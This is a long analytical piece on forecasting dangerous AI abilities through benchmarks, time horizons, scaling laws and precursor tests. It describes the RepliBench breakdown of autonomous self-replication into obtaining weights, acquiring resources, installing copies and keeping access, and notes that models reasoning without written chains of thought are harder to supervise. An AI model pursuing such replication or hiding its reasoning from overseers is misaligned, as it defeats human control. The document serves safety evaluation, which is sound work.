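If one factor explains most of the variation, a single number can stand for a model's general level. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical model, which gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability, except where the benchmark is so easy or so hard that the score stays near 100% or 0%. The median correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, but for one benchmark it is only 0.46. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which would be unnecessary if one number were enough.

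A common scale still doesn't guarantee that equal distances mean equal amounts of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses another scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined it with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems between about 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

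Converting an index into practical ability adds another source of error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may come more from METR's tasks, which are tidier than real research, than from the index. Either way, a developer who set the danger threshold at a certain length of real task and used the index to estimate how far away it was would think it was much closer than it was. The method could also err in the other direction, which would be more dangerous.

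### Abilities that depart from the trend

The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Some of the later models spend extra computation reasoning before they answer. Four models are far too few to establish a change, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. If it held up, it would mean that a new training method can separate abilities that used to move together.

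Krakauer also finds that once the general factor is removed, the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation, but removing a factor to which five benchmarks contribute almost equally produces an average of about −0.25 even if no model is specialised. The pairs that stay positively correlated are better evidence of specialisation. Scores in competition mathematics correlate with scores on graduate-level science questions, and scores in school arithmetic correlate with scores in writing code.

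A larger split may be between tasks whose answers a computer can check and tasks that call for judgement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two and reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of abilities that matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

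Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, although he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The disagreement is easy to state in terms of the general factor g. Suppose that a model's level at some ability is

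ability = a + b × g.

Todd's view is mainly that a is low for open-ended tasks, while a growing chasm implies that b is low too. If a is low, a developer can measure the gap once and allow for it afterwards. If b is low, the gap changes with every generation, and a given rise in the index brings much more progress in some directions than others. The rejected papers and the useless evaluations show a low level at one time. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to repeat the same tests on successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

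Abilities are also uneven on a much finer scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Given four attempts at each question, they got at least one of the 16 answers right in every family, but on average they had only an 86% chance of getting all 16 right.

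A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the same family. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so performance on everyday tasks is probably less uneven. Still, a general factor describes averages over many tasks, which hide this unevenness, and a dangerous plan may depend on a few particular tasks.

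The gap between a model's best and consistent performance can matter a lot for such a plan. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time has a 22% chance of completing the attack, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 61% chance. A two-point difference on a benchmark would then nearly triple the chance of a completed attack. But if an attacker can retry each step until it works, occasional success may be enough, and the weaker model may be almost as dangerous.

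Human intuition is a poor guide to which AI abilities lie close together. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of question. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in images.

### Are dangerous abilities on the common factor?

Most of the benchmarks in these studies test ordinary knowledge, reasoning and programming, so a strong common factor among them doesn't show that dangerous abilities share it. *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor studies reach conflicting results because their tests don't cover all the relevant aspects of intelligence. The method of checking also matters, since *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests disagree about the benchmarks that measure economic usefulness.

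Many dangerous abilities are likely to follow the general trend because they are largely harmless abilities put to harmful use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give automated hacking as an example of such dual use. Repairing a program and breaking into it both require finding its flaws. The argument is weaker for abilities that ordinary customers do not want and developers do not train.

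Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and benchmark scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. The second component in Epoch AI's data slightly supports the contingent view. It distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at agent tasks than their general level would suggest but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern seems to match what Anthropic chose to work on.

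In a deep world, a dangerous ability would improve along with the general factor even if nobody wanted it to, so the general index would be a useful measure of how near danger was. The disadvantage is that several dangerous abilities might arrive in the same step, leaving developers little chance to learn from the first before facing the rest. In a contingent world, an ability that nobody trained would lag behind, which is reassuring only while nobody trains it. If somebody did, perhaps by fine-tuning a released model on specialised material, the ability could rise sharply while the index barely moved.

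Epoch AI suggests testing which possibility is true by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Dangerous abilities would be natural candidates. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

### Weaker on every axis

A developer who distrusts the general factor can use a more cautious inference, the dominance argument. If system A lacks the ability to cause severe harm, and system B is no better than A in any relevant respect, then B should lack that ability too. The argument doesn't require abilities to move together, or even require anyone to know where the danger threshold lies.

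How often developers can use it depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose we compare two random models on nine abilities, the number of dangerous ones that Shevlane and colleagues list. If the abilities are unrelated, the chance that the first model is weaker on all nine is 1/2⁹, or 0.2%. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 and they follow a normal distribution, the chance is 10%. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 50%.

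*Humanity's First Exam* reports both kinds of case. The table gives the percentage chance that a model answers every question in a family correctly on all four attempts.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 47.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra | 86.6 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 71.4 |

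GPT-6.2 Astra matched or beat all 17 other models in all four categories. If these were the only abilities that mattered and Astra could not cause severe harm, neither could the others. This reasoning doesn't work for Hydrogen and Terra, because Hydrogen is better in the first two categories and Terra is better in the last two.

The argument also requires a complete list of axes, since B might excel at something nobody measured. It assumes that more ability never makes a system less able to cause harm. And A must be harmless because of what it cannot do, not because its developer added safeguards. If A refuses dangerous requests and a filter blocks the rest, its clean record is little evidence that a weaker model is safe when anyone can download and modify that model.

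A developer has no scores for a model it is only planning, but it does know the planned inputs, above all the training computation. A model trained with less computation than a harmless predecessor can still be dangerous, because better algorithms, better data and improvements after the main training run can make up the difference. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. Suppose the harmless model used 10²⁶ operations and the new one will use a fifth as many. If the new model's algorithms are three times as efficient and improvements after training add a further factor of five, it will be equivalent to a model with three times the computation of the old one.

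In Ruan and colleagues' equation, computation explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component within most model families, so a smaller model made by the same recipe will very probably be weaker in general. This comparison fails for models from different families, because θ and ν differ between them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that predictions based on benchmark results were more accurate than those based on computation or model size. Heim and Koessler accept that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models need closer study, not as proof that the rest are safe.

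### What followers can learn from leaders

A developer can also learn from its competitors. If a leading company announces that its model has crossed the danger threshold, a company with a slightly weaker model has good reason to believe that danger is near. It also learns which danger to test for, which it could not learn from the early-warning property alone. Capability indexes help it judge the distance between the two models because, as Epoch AI points out, they can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes an internal version at Anthropic that covers about 300 models and combines hundreds of mostly private benchmarks with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the two groups of benchmarks, so comparisons with other companies' models are less certain.

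A developer can also learn from a leader's harmless models. In the earlier example with a uniform prior, a developer at position 60 ran a 12.5% risk of crossing the threshold in its next 5-unit step. If a competitor at 80 has a model still below the threshold, the developer at 60 can take that step without risk, provided both are on the same line. This is the dominance argument again, and uneven profiles limit it in the same way. A company that trains heavily on biological data may develop a dangerous biological ability long before its general index matches the leader's.

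Followers also depend on what leaders notice and publish. A leader may miss an ability in its own model, or keep the model and its test results private. Even a quick announcement may come too late for a competitor already training a model of similar strength.

One company may be ahead in hacking and another in biology, in which case each can learn from the other. A company that is ahead in every area can only judge its next model from its own earlier ones. To do so, it has to use correlations between abilities that it estimated from weaker systems, and these may not hold under a new training method.

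## Do abilities grow smoothly enough for the next system to be foreseen?

When a leading company uses its earlier models to predict its next one, the easiest quantity to predict is training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A score on a particular task is harder to predict, and the harm the model could do in the world is harder still.

During its main training run, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and training loss is the average over all tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this average falls along a smooth curve, a scaling law, as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one version in 2022:

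L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as much computation, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers it to 1.86. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct token then rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

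Loss is predictable because it averages over so many predictions. Suppose some skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a model suddenly acquires it, so that its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.00004, too little to notice on a chart, but a test of that skill would show a large jump. Danger depends on particular skills, often several at once, and on how well people defend themselves. Ability and danger matter more than loss, and both can jump while loss falls smoothly. The formula also covers only the main training run, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

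### The emergence dispute

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores for several families of models against training computation. On an arithmetic test that included adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where accuracy rose sharply. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Nobody could have predicted these gains by extending the smaller models' scores. But each family contained only a few sizes, so a steep, continuous rise between two of them would have looked like a jump.

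In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of an answer were wrong, instead of accepting only perfect answers, the scores improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made small image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

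Their reply uses the same arithmetic as the 50-step cyberattack described earlier. Under the same assumptions, a model that succeeds at each of 20 steps with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,253 |
| 80% | 1% | 87 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |

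As a model's success rate on single steps rises gradually from 80% to 99%, someone who scores whole tasks sees it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

Harm, however, often depends on completing the whole task. An intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps in a break-in but trips an alarm on the last has stolen nothing, and an almost correct recipe for a pathogen may be harmless. Giving partial credit makes test scores rise smoothly, but the ability to cause harm can still jump.

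Still, Schaeffer and colleagues' reply suggests that a developer who wants a warning could measure the reliability of single steps. If each step were 70% reliable, 100 attempts at the whole task would have a 92% chance of producing no successes, so counting completed tasks would reveal almost nothing. But a developer who had watched step reliability climb from 70% to 80% could calculate how often the system would complete the whole task at 95%. To do this, the developer must know what the steps are and be able to test each of them.

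A model may also be able to correct its mistakes. If a model with 80% reliability learned to notice and repair half of its mistakes, that one skill would raise its effective reliability at every step to 90%, and its chance of completing the task from 1% to 12%. This is a realistic possibility, because METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

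Finer-grained scoring does not remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. Even with a continuous score, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on what researchers can learn from small models, likewise concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

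In a 2024 study of five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and other colleagues explained part of the remaining unpredictability. Whether a model chooses the right option depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the right answer's probability rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong answer's rises from 3% to 5%. The model has become better at predicting the correct text, but it still chooses the wrong answer. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, and the loss on the correct text contains little information about them.

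### Predicting a large model from small ones

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used smaller models to predict how well the model would perform. According to its technical report (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It used models trained with at most a thousandth to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and most of the predictions were good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems too rarely for anyone to estimate a trend, and a dangerous ability that has not yet appeared is hard to predict for the same reason.

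Predictions are less reliable across a wider range of tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. In the favourable case, a model's score y follows its loss x through a simple formula,

y = a e^(cx) + b,

so that researchers can fit a, b and c to small models and calculate the score of a large one. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to read, or broke upwards suddenly.

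The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. The experiments differed in details such as the model's design and the number of answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

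A leading company would not necessarily fail to predict 61% of its next model's abilities, because the models in these results were small and Lourie and colleagues tested one kind of formula. In at least one case, a test of yes-or-no questions, the trend was missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, and it became clearer with a wider range. A more flexible method can also do better than a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its mean absolute error was 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and the network also worked on families of models not seen in training.

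An average error of 1.99% is impressive, but it could hide the surprise that a safety team fears. A forecaster who was wrong by 1.1 points on 65 tasks and by 60 points on one other would have the same average. For early warning, researchers should therefore report the largest underestimates as well as the mean.

Another approach is to make a future ability appear early. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on tasks at which they would otherwise only have guessed. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and more training examples made it appear in weaker models still. From this trend, they estimated when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That is far enough ahead to be useful, and is perhaps most of a step between generations.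 But the developer must already know which ability to look for and have suitable training examples, which for weapons work would themselves be dangerous.

Researchers can sometimes avoid forecasting by comparing models of equal loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) have the same capabilities, even capabilities that nobody could have predicted. As the results on different texts show, this holds only if the models' training data are similar enough. The comparison would mostly help developers behind the leader, since the leader has no earlier model of equal loss to consult.

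### A year of forecasts and what came of them

Forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, can be tested over a longer period because developers have kept releasing new models since people made them. In its original paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated that OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

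The present system's abilities are themselves hard to measure. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

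*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer can therefore estimate how fast its systems' abilities are growing more accurately than their current level, but it needs both to estimate how far they are from a danger threshold.

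Even the speed of growth depends on which part of the record one uses. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 320 minutes. The table projects that figure one year ahead, using METR's doubling times for three periods.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
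| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

The choice of period changes the forecast almost fivefold. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, chose a value near the lower end. Her median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40, she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In February METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Cotra concluded she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

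The update by Kinniment and colleagues came in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means a horizon of around 40 hours, the trend since 2023 came closest, while Cotra's first median was too low by a factor of about 1.7 and her revised guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5.

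This comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks again. METR had warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the earlier tasks. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Others expected faster growth than occurred, or expected growth to slow. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours as measured at the time. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computation. That slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling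 time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year.

A forecast of the general trend that is wrong by about a factor of two is off by one doubling, which now takes around four months. Such a forecast would still be useful to a developer looking one generation ahead.

A worse forecasting error concerned what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Developers read this written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) to check what a model is doing, so a model that can work without it is harder to supervise. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a task, measured by the time a human would need, they can complete without written reasoning. It found that this horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. The median forecast, based on data up to April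 2026, was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, with 30 minutes expected by the end of the decade.

GPT-6 Astra appeared within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the model scored so close to the top of the test that the range could be as wide as 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. At the old rate of one doubling a year, a rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken 2.3 to 3.7 years. The improvement was especially clear in tasks that require a chain of dependent steps. Nothing in the previous seven years of fairly regular growth suggested that the next model would depart from the trend.

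Trends can also speed up or slow down for reasons that don't appear in past data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

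In Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside companies, however, the time horizon that OpenAI measured in its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. The gap between the measured and forecast horizons was therefore widening.

### Changes inside the network

A model's behaviour may change suddenly after a long period of gradual change inside it. If researchers could see the internal change, they might get a warning that no test of behaviour would give them.

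The best-understood example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic results, with some entries left out for testing. A network soon memorised the entries it was trained on while doing no better than chance on the rest. Then, after much more training, it began to get the missing entries right too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, showing it 30% of the possible pairs. They examined the inner workings of the trained network and found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle and added them using trigonometric identities. Knowing this, they could measure how far the method had developed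 in copies of the network saved during training.

One measure kept only the parts of the calculation that belonged to the trigonometric method and checked how well the network performed with those alone. Another removed those parts and checked how much worse the network became on the pairs it had memorised. Both showed the method developing gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs remained poor. Most of the sudden improvement on unseen pairs came afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

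Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only because they already knew the method the finished model used. A developer trying to tell whether an unfamiliar danger is near has no finished system to analyze. The developer could use such a measure to track a known ability through later training runs, as long as the new model implements that ability in the same way.

Other internal signals appear too late to give useful warning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. These form within a short period early in training, which explains why the model's ability to learn from its context improves sharply during the same period.

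More general measures don't require researchers to know what a network is learning. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient, which reflects how freely a network's parameters can vary without making its predictions worse. They used it to divide the training of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, into stages, including some that are hard to see in the loss curve. But a developer can't tell from such a measure alone whether a change is dangerous. A large model presumably goes through a great many such changes, almost all of them harmless, so an alarm that responded to every one would nearly always be false.

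The largest of these networks are far smaller than today's leading models, and nobody appears to have used an internal measure to predict a dangerous ability in a leading model before behavioural tests revealed it. Even if such a measure worked, the warning would come during a training run, in time for developers to pause the run but too late for them to decide whether to start it.

### How often technologies jump

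The record of other technologies gives some idea of how likely a large jump is. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for advances that came far ahead of their previous trend. It measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, an invention that takes it to 800 today brings 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counted any discontinuity of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

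| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a discontinuity of more than 10 years | 20 |
| All such discontinuities | 88 |
| Large discontinuities | 39 |
| Large and robust discontinuities | 14 |
| Events that caused the large and robust ones | 10 |

In the trends AI Impacts studied, an average of 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. If each generation of AI models counted as one data point, the chance of at least one such jump in ten generations would be 13%. AI Impacts regards its figures as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It examined two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, and found no jump in either equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The contest results included AlexNet, the 2012 network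 that made deep learning famous.

The number of discontinuities researchers find in a trend depends on which curve they expect it to follow. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows 11 discontinuities if they expect linear or exponential growth, but none if they expect a curve that accelerates more sharply. METR's forecasters face the same ambiguity about which curve to expect.

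For early warning, though, the study's cutoff of ten years of progress is much too high. If time horizons double every four months, ten years is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion, but a developer could cross the danger threshold with a jump of two years. GPT-6 Astra's leap in reasoning without writing was worth only about two to four years at the previous rate, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. The low rate of huge jumps is good evidence against a leap from present chatbots to godlike machines in one generation, but it is little help in judging whether a developer will be wrong by one or two steps.

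AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also reviews arguments that AI is an exception and finds none convincing, although it considers the question open. It sets aside cases in which a quantity rises from zero, since every new technology does that for some measure. It argues that if the new quantity were important, some broader measure would usually jump too. That argument is reasonable for economic output but less reassuring for severe harm, where the broader measure might be the number of people killed.

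### Steady progress, sudden danger

Some of the most abrupt jumps in the history of technology came from gradual trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year after 1903. Until 1919 they could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping, so their growing speed did not affect the record for the fastest crossing, which ships held. The first non-stop flight that year was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so many years of gradual improvement in speed appeared in the record all at once.

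An AI system that lacks only one of the skills for a dangerous plan could become dangerous suddenly when it gains that skill, because its other skills may by then be far beyond what the plan requires. AI Impacts discusses a similar argument about replacing human workers, and objects that a new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once, because people can use it for part of a job and do the rest themselves. Similarly, a criminal can supply an ability that a model lacks, so danger from misuse should grow more gradually, with the most skilled criminals benefiting first. The objection is weaker for a system acting on its own, which would need every ability itself.

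An ability that arrives suddenly can still be foreseen. To cross an ocean, a ballistic missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots, many times faster than the aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted that the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap once rockets could reach that far. Such a forecast required knowing which quantities to watch and the value at which they would matter. For nuclear weapons, nobody knew these things until shortly before the weapons appeared. The power of explosives per unit of weight rose roughly fourfold over about a thousand years and then, in 1945, more than two-thousandfold. The weapons relied on a newly discovered physical process, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to work at all.

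A single steady trend can also produce a sudden change. Suppose a dangerous project would take a person 40 hours, and a model is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the project in each hour's worth of work. If the model's time horizon is h hours, its chance of finishing is 2^(−40/h).

| Time horizon | Chance of finishing the 40-hour project |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.4% |
| 10 hours | 6% |
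| 20 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 71% |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the chance of success goes from 0.4% to 25% in a little over seven months. Whether that counts as sudden depends on how often the developer tests. A developer that tests at every doubling would see 6% in between and could recognise the pattern, but one that goes straight from a 5-hour model to a 20-hour model would see the project go from almost never succeeding to succeeding one time in four.

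Contests can make the change even sharper. In chess, a program that improves from 200 rating points below its opponent to 200 above should go from scoring about 24% to about 76%. Its chance of winning a 25-game match without draws goes from 0.2% to 99.8%. If AI systems compete repeatedly against human defenders, and the overall result depends on who wins most of the time, a modest, steady gain in skill could reverse that result.

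Real tasks also fit the smooth curve less well than the table implies. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore have a 50% success rate on a set of tasks but a success rate near 50% on few of the tasks themselves. On any particular dangerous project, a developer may see its systems go from consistent failure to consistent success with little in between.

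The early-warning property doesn't require predicting which dangerous project the next model will make possible. If different abilities jump at different times, the share of tasks that become possible with each generation may be fairly regular even though each jump is a surprise. Suppose a developer keeps a list of hard tasks that its present model always fails, and that each recent generation has succeeded at about 15% of the tasks its predecessor failed. The developer could use that rate in place of the invented 10% in the earlier calculation about five independent dangers. If the five are about as hard as the tasks on the list, the chance that the next model brings at least one of them is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%.

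A developer could make this calculation with records it probably already has, without predicting any single ability. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the listed tasks match the dangerous ones. If the dangerous tasks are much harder, the chance will be far below 56% for now, and the developer will need some other sign that systems are getting close to being able to do them.

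## Do milder abilities appear before the dangerous ones?

One warning sign would be a precursor capability, a milder ability that models acquire before a dangerous one. A developer who found it would know that the dangerous ability was near. If a thorough search didn't find it, the developer would have some reason to go ahead and develop a more capable system. Barnett and Thiergart find this idea, stated or implied, in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

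### Working backwards from a harm

To choose a precursor, evaluators start with a harm and describe how an AI system could cause it. They list the abilities this would require, then look for ones that are easier than the whole task and safe to test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of tests for autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself across the internet. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that traces a failure back to the events that must combine to cause it. It concluded that a system would need four abilities: obtaining its own parameters, acquiring money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to them. It then developed 20 groups of tasks to test these abilities and ran them in a closed environment, using simulated payment and cloud services where it could.

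The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or in 9 groups when only the hardest versions of the tasks are counted. All seven failed a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use. The institute concludes that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, at least by the path the institute considered. It does not claim that a model that can do every task could replicate, because the model might fail to combine them.

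### Components and correlates

This reasoning works only if each task tests a necessary component of the dangerous ability. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call such components "but for" skills and explain them using the example of a burglary. To empty a vault, a thief must be able to pick its lock, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires the ability to see or feel the vault. A correlate, by contrast, usually accompanies the dangerous ability but isn't necessary for it. Many vault thieves may know a lot about jewellery, but a thief who knows nothing about it can still empty the vault.

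The difference matters most when a test finds nothing. In the earlier example, a developer thought there was a 10% chance that a danger lay within one step, and lowered this to 3% when there was no alarm. If the alarm had been a component that always appears at least one step before the danger, its absence would have lowered the chance to zero.

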